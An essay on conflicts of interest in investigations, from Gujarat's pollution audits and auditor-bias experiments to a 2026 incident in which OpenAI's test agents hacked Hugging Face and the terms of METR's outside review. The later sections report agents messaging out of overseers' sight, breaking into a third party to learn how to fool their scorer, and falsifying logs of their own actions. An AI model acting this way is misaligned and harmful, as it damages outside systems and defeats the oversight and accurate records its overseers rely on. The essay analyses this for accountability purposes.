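In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because the regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired an audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false readings.

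But the factory still chose the auditor and paid the fee. An auditor who reported heavy pollution could expect to lose the client, while a reputation for leniency brought in new ones. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did nothing with them.

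At 233 factories, which they picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

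The other 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at some of these factories too. The auditors there did not expect a check, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator.

### What the repeat measurements found

The ordinary audits were of little use in judging whether a factory's boiler chimney emitted too much dust and soot. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories they had checked under the old system were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Even if the 7% reported as violators were all over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

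The auditors also reported suspiciously similar numbers. They placed 73% of the dust readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. This cluster can't be explained by factories aiming to pollute just under the limit, or by the authorities setting the limit where most factories already were, because the colleges would then have found it too. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. A clean factory gains nothing from an inflated reading, so some auditors were probably saving the cost of a measurement by writing down a safe number.

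The reform removed most of the false reporting but not all of it. These figures come from the end of the second year:

| | Factory chooses and pays | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: audits minus repeat measurements | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Dust readings just below the limit: audits and repeat measurements | 73% and 19% | 39% and 14% |
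| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The fall from 29 to 5 points is a reduction of about 80% in false reports of compliance. The standard deviation here measures how widely the repeat readings varied, and it can represent a large amount of pollution. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water received no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

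Factories with reformed audits also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

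The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These factories faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against readings up to one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to punish it severely.

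### The same auditors under both systems

Picking the factories at random made the two groups comparable, but not necessarily their auditors. Honest audit firms might have been keener to join the reformed scheme, and the results would then reflect their honesty rather than the effect of the reform.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory with reformed audits than at one that had hired it directly. The factories with reformed audits were not dirtier, so the firm was evidently adjusting its reports to the terms of the job. Higher income alone is also unlikely to have made auditors more honest, since a firm could have used the extra money for its work at both groups of factories.

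The comparison has limits. When the researchers measured the same firms against the repeat readings, a stricter test, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, and the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.12). An audit firm could also have several teams, so the comparison may not follow the same individuals.

Besides removing the conflict of interest, the experiment added surprise checks, better pay and eventually a reward for accuracy, all at the same factories, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. There were too few factories to test the changes separately, and some changes would probably have failed on their own. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money without doing a better audit, and one who was checked but still depended on factories for work would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

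Reported pollution at the factories with reformed audits rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy. The bonus may have caused this, but something else could have changed at the same time. The experiment cannot show what random assignment alone would have achieved, which is unfortunate because random assignment is the part of the reform closest to organisational independence.

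Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. This fits the idea that who pays an agency affects its ratings, although the agencies were not assigned at random.

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the reform on 23 January 2015. The new guidelines provided for random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, which supported the study. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI evaluators, in which companies would pay into a fund and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator.

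### Does bias need dishonesty?

The Gujarat auditors seem to have known they were misreporting, since a person can't unknowingly write down a reading for a sample they never took. Most people who review an agency's failures would be insulted by the comparison, and many of them would be right. It is harder to tell whether a conflict of interest also slants the conclusions of an honest investigator.

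In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company being audited had hired them, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

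This effect is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). When the auditors worked out their own figures for the same cases, the results were in the same direction but not significant. Still, nobody had any money at stake, and the auditors had reason to be on guard. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

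Two further experiments tested whether people could drop a partisan view when they had a reason to. Each involved 112 people, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same description of a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Then they gave the researchers a private estimate of what the company was really worth, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on.

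| | First experiment with agents | Second experiment with agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | How the agents were paid | How well agents knew their clients |
| Average private estimate, sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Average private estimate, buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Gap between the two sides | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that agents thought their roles had caused | About $1.0 million | About $1.8 million |

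In both experiments the gap was slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large. The agents knew that their roles had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, 57% of them bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Agents on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the deal or on future work from the client. Whether agents had chatted with their clients or never met them also made no significant difference. These results are weak evidence that money and friendship don't matter, because each combination of side and condition had only about nine agents.

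The more serious objection is that the agents had already taken a side in their public advice. Some may have repeated it in private to seem consistent, and $3 gave them little reason to change their minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that professionals would feel at least as much pressure to be consistent. That is plausible for an agency that publicly defends itself before its investigation starts, as South Korea's transport ministry did the day after the Jeju Air crash. It is less relevant to an investigator who has not yet taken a public position.

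The flat fee didn't help in the laboratory, but it was part of a reform that worked in Gujarat. The difference is probably that the auditors in Gujarat could report accurately whenever they had an incentive to, because they had instruments and another team could repeat their measurements. The agents in the laboratory had to judge what an unfamiliar company was worth. Rewarding accuracy doesn't help much when people can't tell which way their judgement is biased, so incentives can correct deliberate misreporting more easily than honest mistakes.

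### Moral seduction

The three researchers had already set out a broader theory with the psychologist Philip Tetlock in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). Under this theory, which they called *moral seduction*, pressures that build up gradually lead professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without noticing that they are doing so. People look for evidence that supports the answer they want and examine contrary evidence more critically. They also tend to adopt the views of those they answer to, which for an auditor means the client and the firm's partners. An unhappy client is also a more immediate concern for an auditor than the distant possibility of a lawsuit.

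The theory also describes how small concessions grow. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, but objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. By the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation to avoid admitting earlier mistakes, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are both engaged in a cover-up. An aviation authority that approved a faulty valve and then ignored a warning letter about it would be in a similar position, since admitting the second error would expose the first.

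If this is right, looking for guilty individuals will miss most of the problem. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, held hearings on whether consulting work compromised auditors. The commissioners wanted a memo or email that proved deliberate bias, and the industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues point out that an auditor who is unaware of being biased would never write such a memo. This answers the industry well, but it also means researchers can't use the absence of a memo to tell a biased auditor from an honest one. They need comparisons across many cases.

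An internal watchdog is not necessarily enough. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to keep its auditors accurate and independent. The group had the expertise to do this but was not independent in practice, and the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

The evidence for the theory is uneven. Psychologists have documented self-serving judgement in many settings, but the four-year slide is a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. Studies of whether large consulting fees bias audits have had conflicting results. The theory also predicts that people are more biased when they only approve someone else's figures than when they produce their own. In 2010 Moore and colleagues varied which task their professional auditors did first, and the order made no significant difference.

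Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, objected that the theory took too little account of recent reforms, which changed incentives for audited companies as well as auditors. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives personally liable for inaccurate accounts. The objection is reasonable, because a biased auditor does less harm if the client's accounts are already honest. Nelson wanted more research into the effects of these reforms.

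Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's. The industry's use of an argument doesn't make it wrong, but the point about risk is somewhat persuasive, since waiting for conclusive evidence means companies keep paying the people who check their accounts.

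### What disclosure repairs

The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict, which is less drastic than replacing the auditor. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. It costs little and lets everyone keep their jobs. The hope is that readers who know about a conflict will discount what they are told.

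People often don't discount advice enough when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure could even make the advice worse. That paper and the same researchers' *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) give two reasons. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel entitled to push harder because they have given fair warning.

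Other experiments have found more favourable results for disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these results often come from artificial situations in which the adviser is obviously lying on purpose. Listeners can act on a warning more easily when they know the adviser is lying than when the adviser is sincere, as most doctors and official investigators presumably are.

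Competition may matter too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had a reason to overstate the value of one jar. The researchers concluded that compulsory disclosure could make the problem worse, and might be unnecessary where advisers had to compete for clients. The public can't choose another aviation authority, so this finding offers little reassurance about official inquiries.

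Disclosure seems most useful when it leads people to avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money, which found that disclosure could help if advisers were able to turn down the conflicting interest. An investigator who must declare an old job in the certification office might decline the case, and the agency could appoint someone else. But if the agency is investigating itself, its own conflict remains whoever it appoints.

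Disclosure also harms honest people. Across six experiments with 1,766 participants, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that disclosure made people think worse of an adviser's character even when the advice was good and they had the information to recognize this. A sound internal review could lose trust in the same way.

Even when an agency discloses its conflict of interest, its incident review may still be missing evidence. Readers can put less weight on a clean report, but they can't find out what investigators would have learned from interviews they didn't conduct or files they didn't open.

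### From factory chimneys to disasters

In Gujarat, a team from an engineering college could repeat an auditor's measurements ten days later, which provided a basis for an accuracy bonus. An agency reviewing its own disaster has to decide why a single event happened and which earlier decisions mattered. Nobody can check those conclusions by repeating the event, and there is no known correct answer on which to base a bonus.

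The auditors' interests also differed from an agency's. They wanted repeat business from factories, while an agency is protecting its reputation, powers and staff. Factory audits attract little attention, but journalists, courts and bereaved families may examine a disaster report line by line. That scrutiny could make investigators more careful or more afraid to admit the agency's failures. The experiments don't test which effect is stronger.

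The laboratory studies are closer to an incident review in one respect, because they involved ambiguous judgements. But the agents were mostly young adults playing a role for a few dollars, with no professional training in impartiality and no penalty for mistakes. An experienced investigator might do better, although the professional auditors also showed bias.

So the size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to official inquiries, and neither set of experiments shows how often agencies excuse themselves. The methods are easier to adopt. A government could keep a list of qualified outside investigators, draw a name at random after an incident, and pay from a fund that the agency doesn't control. For smaller incidents that agencies still investigate themselves, it could pick some completed reviews at random for an outsider to repeat. The outsider would need to go back to the witnesses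 and the files, whereas the World Bank's evaluators mostly reread the report.

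## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: outside investigators on a company's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. No safety board was responsible for finding out why. OpenAI investigated itself and invited three outside researchers to study part of the incident. This produced two assessments, but OpenAI chose the researchers, agreed on the questions with them and supplied most of their evidence.

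The incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It gave problems from the ExploitGym benchmark to tens of thousands of *agents*, AI models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

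### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the outside investigators' findings in 91 pages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures whether AI systems could become dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI research organisation.

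OpenAI's account covered events from the first signs of trouble in May to the days after the attack, including the company's failure to notice. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that monitoring systems had not alerted the staff running the test. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

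The outside investigators focused on a single week and on the agents. They counted about 1,200 agents that had used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The outside investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer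 never made that check, so the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat.

This correction is weak evidence about conflicts of interest. OpenAI gave the first explanation within days, before anyone could have read most of the records, and it was no more favorable to the company than the second. The outsiders read the records more closely, which is enough to explain the difference.

OpenAI's admission about its monitoring is more notable because it went against the company's interest. But OpenAI could hardly have claimed that its monitoring worked, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. OpenAI also qualified the admission with "the benefit of hindsight", which leaves open how clear the signals were at the time. The outside investigators couldn't answer that question because their scope excluded the safeguards.

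#### How far the reports confirm each other

Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI based its report partly on the outside investigators' work. The investigators worked from records that OpenAI had collected, and they revised their draft after OpenAI commented on it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its contents. If the records were misleading, both reports could contain the same mistake.

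That was a real possibility, because some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The outsiders found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, the logs of what each agent did and wrote. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but the outsiders could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Hugging Face provided a more independent check. In late July it had published an analysis based on its own systems, counting roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It also reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. Hugging Face had an interest too, since the agents had got through its security, but it had no reason to protect OpenAI. It could confirm the attack but couldn't explain it, because it could not see what had happened inside OpenAI.

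#### What neither report settled

Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. The outside investigators answered their question about prompts with a summary, which said that the agents had to use one specified weakness in each target and that the instructions warned other approaches would fail. The exact prompt would let other researchers judge whether OpenAI's wording had made cheating more likely.

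OpenAI reported that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". This is perhaps the most important sentence in either report for preventing another incident, but the outside investigators could not follow it up. Their scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Neither report contained an outsider's judgement of whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

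### The terms of access

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company first offered them two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They revised the report substantially because of the extra visits.

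OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators more than it had promised. But it could have stopped after two days, and the public would then have had a report based on a sample the company had picked.

Before it reached the agreement, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this one, which The Decoder summarised. Comparing it with the terms METR accepted shows what the investigators had to do without:

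| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents, but not the research model behind the other 95% |
| Full transcripts, or a way to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interview staff | Spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Origins in training were out of scope |
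| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had encrypted the research model and that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution after the attack, but it meant that nobody could run the model again under slightly different conditions, which is the obvious way to test an explanation of what it had done.

#### The questions OpenAI left out

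OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The end date fits the other evidence. But agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The periods before and after these dates would have been useful for judging how well the company supervised its agents.

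The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The company's own investigation, its planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards were out of scope.

These terms let the investigators study the immediate cause in great detail but left OpenAI to examine most of the systemic causes itself. In the invented air accident, this would be like letting an outside expert ask anything about the captain but not how the authority had approved the valve.

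The seventh question, to which the answer was yes, was a partial exception. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat. This finding is well supported, but it shifts some attention from OpenAI to the people who built the test. OpenAI chose that test and, by its own account, let the agents reason for far longer than its public products allow.

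#### Redaction and payment

OpenAI allowed the outside investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their public report. Their private report to the company had quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations in the public version, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some detail about how the research model had been trained and used. At the top of the report, the investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

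That declaration is a useful safeguard because it lets readers see where a company has cut something important, even if they can't see what. But it doesn't cover the influence a company can have by commenting on a draft. OpenAI did this too, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Most authors benefit from such comments, but an interested party can also use them to shift a report's emphasis without changing any of its facts, and nobody outside can compare the drafts.

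METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The credits were for the investigation and would have had little value as a bribe. Without them, though, three people could not have read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. Its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and one failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators admitted that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them deliberately. They found no case of this and checked what they could by hand. Still, the slant they did find would tend to make the agents look better, however honest the human investigators were.

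### The next invitation

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They had worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future serious incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

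Few investigators admit something like this, and the admission makes the three more trustworthy in one respect, since they could easily have kept quiet. Their two statements are also compatible, because every claim in the report may be correct even if the investigators softened a sentence or accepted a redaction they might otherwise have fought. Readers can be somewhat confident in the report's claims but can't tell how it would differ if METR had not needed another invitation.

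The worry was partly for the public, which learns less about the next incident if companies stop admitting outsiders. A cautious draft can therefore seem like the responsible choice, which makes the pressure harder to resist than an offer of money would be. The experiments with auditors and agents suggest that knowing about such a bias isn't enough to remove it.

METR also depends on AI companies for access. For a study in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and much non-public information, and it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No public body had produced a comparable survey. METR could hardly repeat that work if the companies stopped trusting it.

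### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside the company instead of arriving after an incident. Anthropic described its agreement in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | August investigation at OpenAI | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
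|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three researchers for METR | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Redaction | Any non-public information beyond the general terms | Narrow redactions only | Confidential information |
| Publication | Published after OpenAI's comments and redactions | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |

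Anthropic's written terms gave METR the stronger position. OpenAI's right to redact looks wider than Anthropic's, because "confidential" could describe almost anything inside an AI company. The difference will depend on who decides whether a redaction is narrow enough. A delay could also matter a great deal after an incident, when other companies may be running similar tests, though a right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

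Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits in one way, because people in the building can see an incident develop and don't depend on files that someone else has chosen. But a bank can't choose its examiners, and they have a legal right to see its records, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company. Access is also not enough if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had legal powers and 31 unresolved findings, and the bank still failed.

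An evaluator's long stay at a company could create another conflict of interest. Suppose an embedded evaluator reviews the company's monitoring in March and finds it adequate, and agents get past it in June. If the same evaluator then investigates, it will have to judge its own review, which puts it in much the same position as the aviation authority that approved the valve. A company could avoid this fairly easily by bringing in a different group after an incident, and OpenAI has four to choose from. It would be better still if someone other than OpenAI chose the group, as in the proposal for a central fund and a separate administrator.

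### Compulsory or voluntary access

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in September 2026 that the public cannot depend on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures" for a full account. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that other critics also complained that companies let groups like METR in but control the scope, terms and time. Some wanted the law to give investigators access to any AI company after a sufficiently serious incident and full control over what they publish.

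Johnson also described a case that supports them, in which a government couldn't investigate an incident at first because it hadn't heard about it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify his government until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general inbox.

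With compulsory powers, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have demanded the records from May, questioned managers about the missed signals and examined the later break-ins at OpenAI. They also would not have needed to worry about being invited back, just as the NTSB doesn't have to please Boeing to investigate another Boeing crash.

The best argument for voluntary access is that it worked quickly. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, eight days after the company accepted responsibility, and the findings came out four weeks later. The NTSB took about a year to report on the collision over Washington. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its researchers answered questions while their own investigation was still under way. A subpoena might have produced the same transcripts, but much later and after a legal dispute, and the researchers'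 answers would perhaps have been less helpful.

But some of that speed came from leaving out the hardest questions. Compulsory powers also don't stop a company from cooperating early. The NTSB relies heavily on manufacturers' engineers, and both sides know that the board can keep investigating if a manufacturer stops helping. METR doesn't treat the August report as final, since its July proposal presented narrow first investigations as a way to get basic facts out before a longer inquiry. The voluntary arrangement provided the first investigation, but no one could oblige OpenAI to allow the longer inquiry.

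### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves the main inquiry to the company. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report a serious incident to a national authority and then investigate it without delay. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects some of the evidence, but the first account of what went wrong still comes from the provider that may have caused it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

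The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with help from independent experts. But these powers belong to the regulator, which may have overlooked the same risk. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This exemption could well cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, since about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

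In the United States, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic largely control the investigation and public reporting of these incidents. Several bills in Congress would change part of this:

- **Independent audits.** The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to outside audits. OpenAI supports parts of it, the first time it has backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
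- **Evidence.** A House bill from July would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records for investigators, including the models themselves, as described in Representative Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.
- **A risk board.** The text of a Senate bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) would place a board on AI risks inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department.

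An audit checks a model or a company's procedures, usually before anything has gone wrong, so it doesn't replace an investigation. The FRONTIER Act would also set up a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. An employee could lose their job for reporting an incident through the official channel. This is a practical problem, as an FAA specialist waited until she retired to speak to investigators about the Washington collision.

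### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States recently had a board for investigating serious computer security incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, describes its powers and its end.

The board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. Only the president, the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could assign its cases. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government and private computer systems. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, was an undersecretary in the same department.

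Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. The board never reviewed that hack. The first of its three completed reviews covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. There may have been good practical reasons for the change, since the flaw was new and urgent. But a SolarWinds review would have required the board to examine how well its own department had protected the government.

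The board's members also included people from private technology and security companies. They brought expertise that the government lacked, but they could be judging a competitor, a customer or a supplier. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in 2025 that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". He asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it.

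Despite its weak powers and its place in the government, the board was able to criticize a company harshly. In April 2024 it concluded that hackers linked to China had read senior US officials' email because of a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, one of the government's main software suppliers. Nobody knows whether the board would have been as hard on the department that housed it, because none of its three reviews tested this.

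In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed all the board's members, describing this as a way to cut costs. The dismissals ended the board's unfinished review of how Chinese hackers had penetrated American telephone networks. A year earlier, Herr (2024) had told a Senate committee that the board was not yet in its final form, and that Congress should debate its independence as it had once debated the NTSB's. Congress had not settled that question, so the administration could dismiss the members without congressional approval.

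The vacancy became more noticeable in November 2026, when Microsoft, the FAA and the National Security Agency all had serious computer failures within six days. Officials did not attribute any of them to hackers. Each organisation explained its own failure, and the FAA was investigating alongside the contractor that had been installing equipment at one of the sites involved. The old board might not have taken these cases, because it had never examined an accidental failure.

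### The proposed replacements

On 17 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to determine the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Silvers supports the bill, which would give such reviews a basis in law. But the board would be part of CISA, much as Congress first made the NTSB part of the Department of Transportation.

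Markey's September bill follows the NTSB's later design more closely. The bill's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The president would nominate members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could issue subpoenas, employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and investigate near misses. It would also look for gaps in federal oversight but would not assign legal fault.

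The bill's scope has a weakness, though. As Johnson described it, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company that hosts AI models, and its lawyers and OpenAI's could argue at length about whether it counts as critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack helped prompt the bill, so it would be odd if the board could not investigate a similar attack.

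Neither bill has passed, and both will expire if Congress does not act before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The parties also disagree about whether new rules are needed. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at a House hearing in early December, Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for regulation, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

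### Would a public investigator be free of conflict?

A public board would not need OpenAI to invite it back, but it would depend on a government with its own interests in AI. The US government wants American AI companies to stay ahead of China's. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI. Federal agencies also buy AI models, and NIST tests them.

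Each of these roles could give the government a reason to prefer a particular finding. If NIST had tested a model and found no serious danger, a board inside NIST would have to consider whether its colleagues' tests had missed something. If an agency had already bought the model, a damaging report could embarrass the officials who approved the purchase. A government promoting the model abroad might want to delay the report, or have it put more weight on how one customer had used the model. Japan's nuclear safety agency had a similar conflict of interest when it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

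CISA would be a somewhat better host than NIST, because it doesn't promote AI exports. However, it advises federal agencies and companies on security, so its advice could contribute to a successful attack. It also needs good relations with the companies a board would investigate. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers were also proposing closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. That would probably help CISA defend networks, but it would make it less suitable to host a board that has to criticise those providers. In November President Trump nominated the security chief of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government, to lead CISA.

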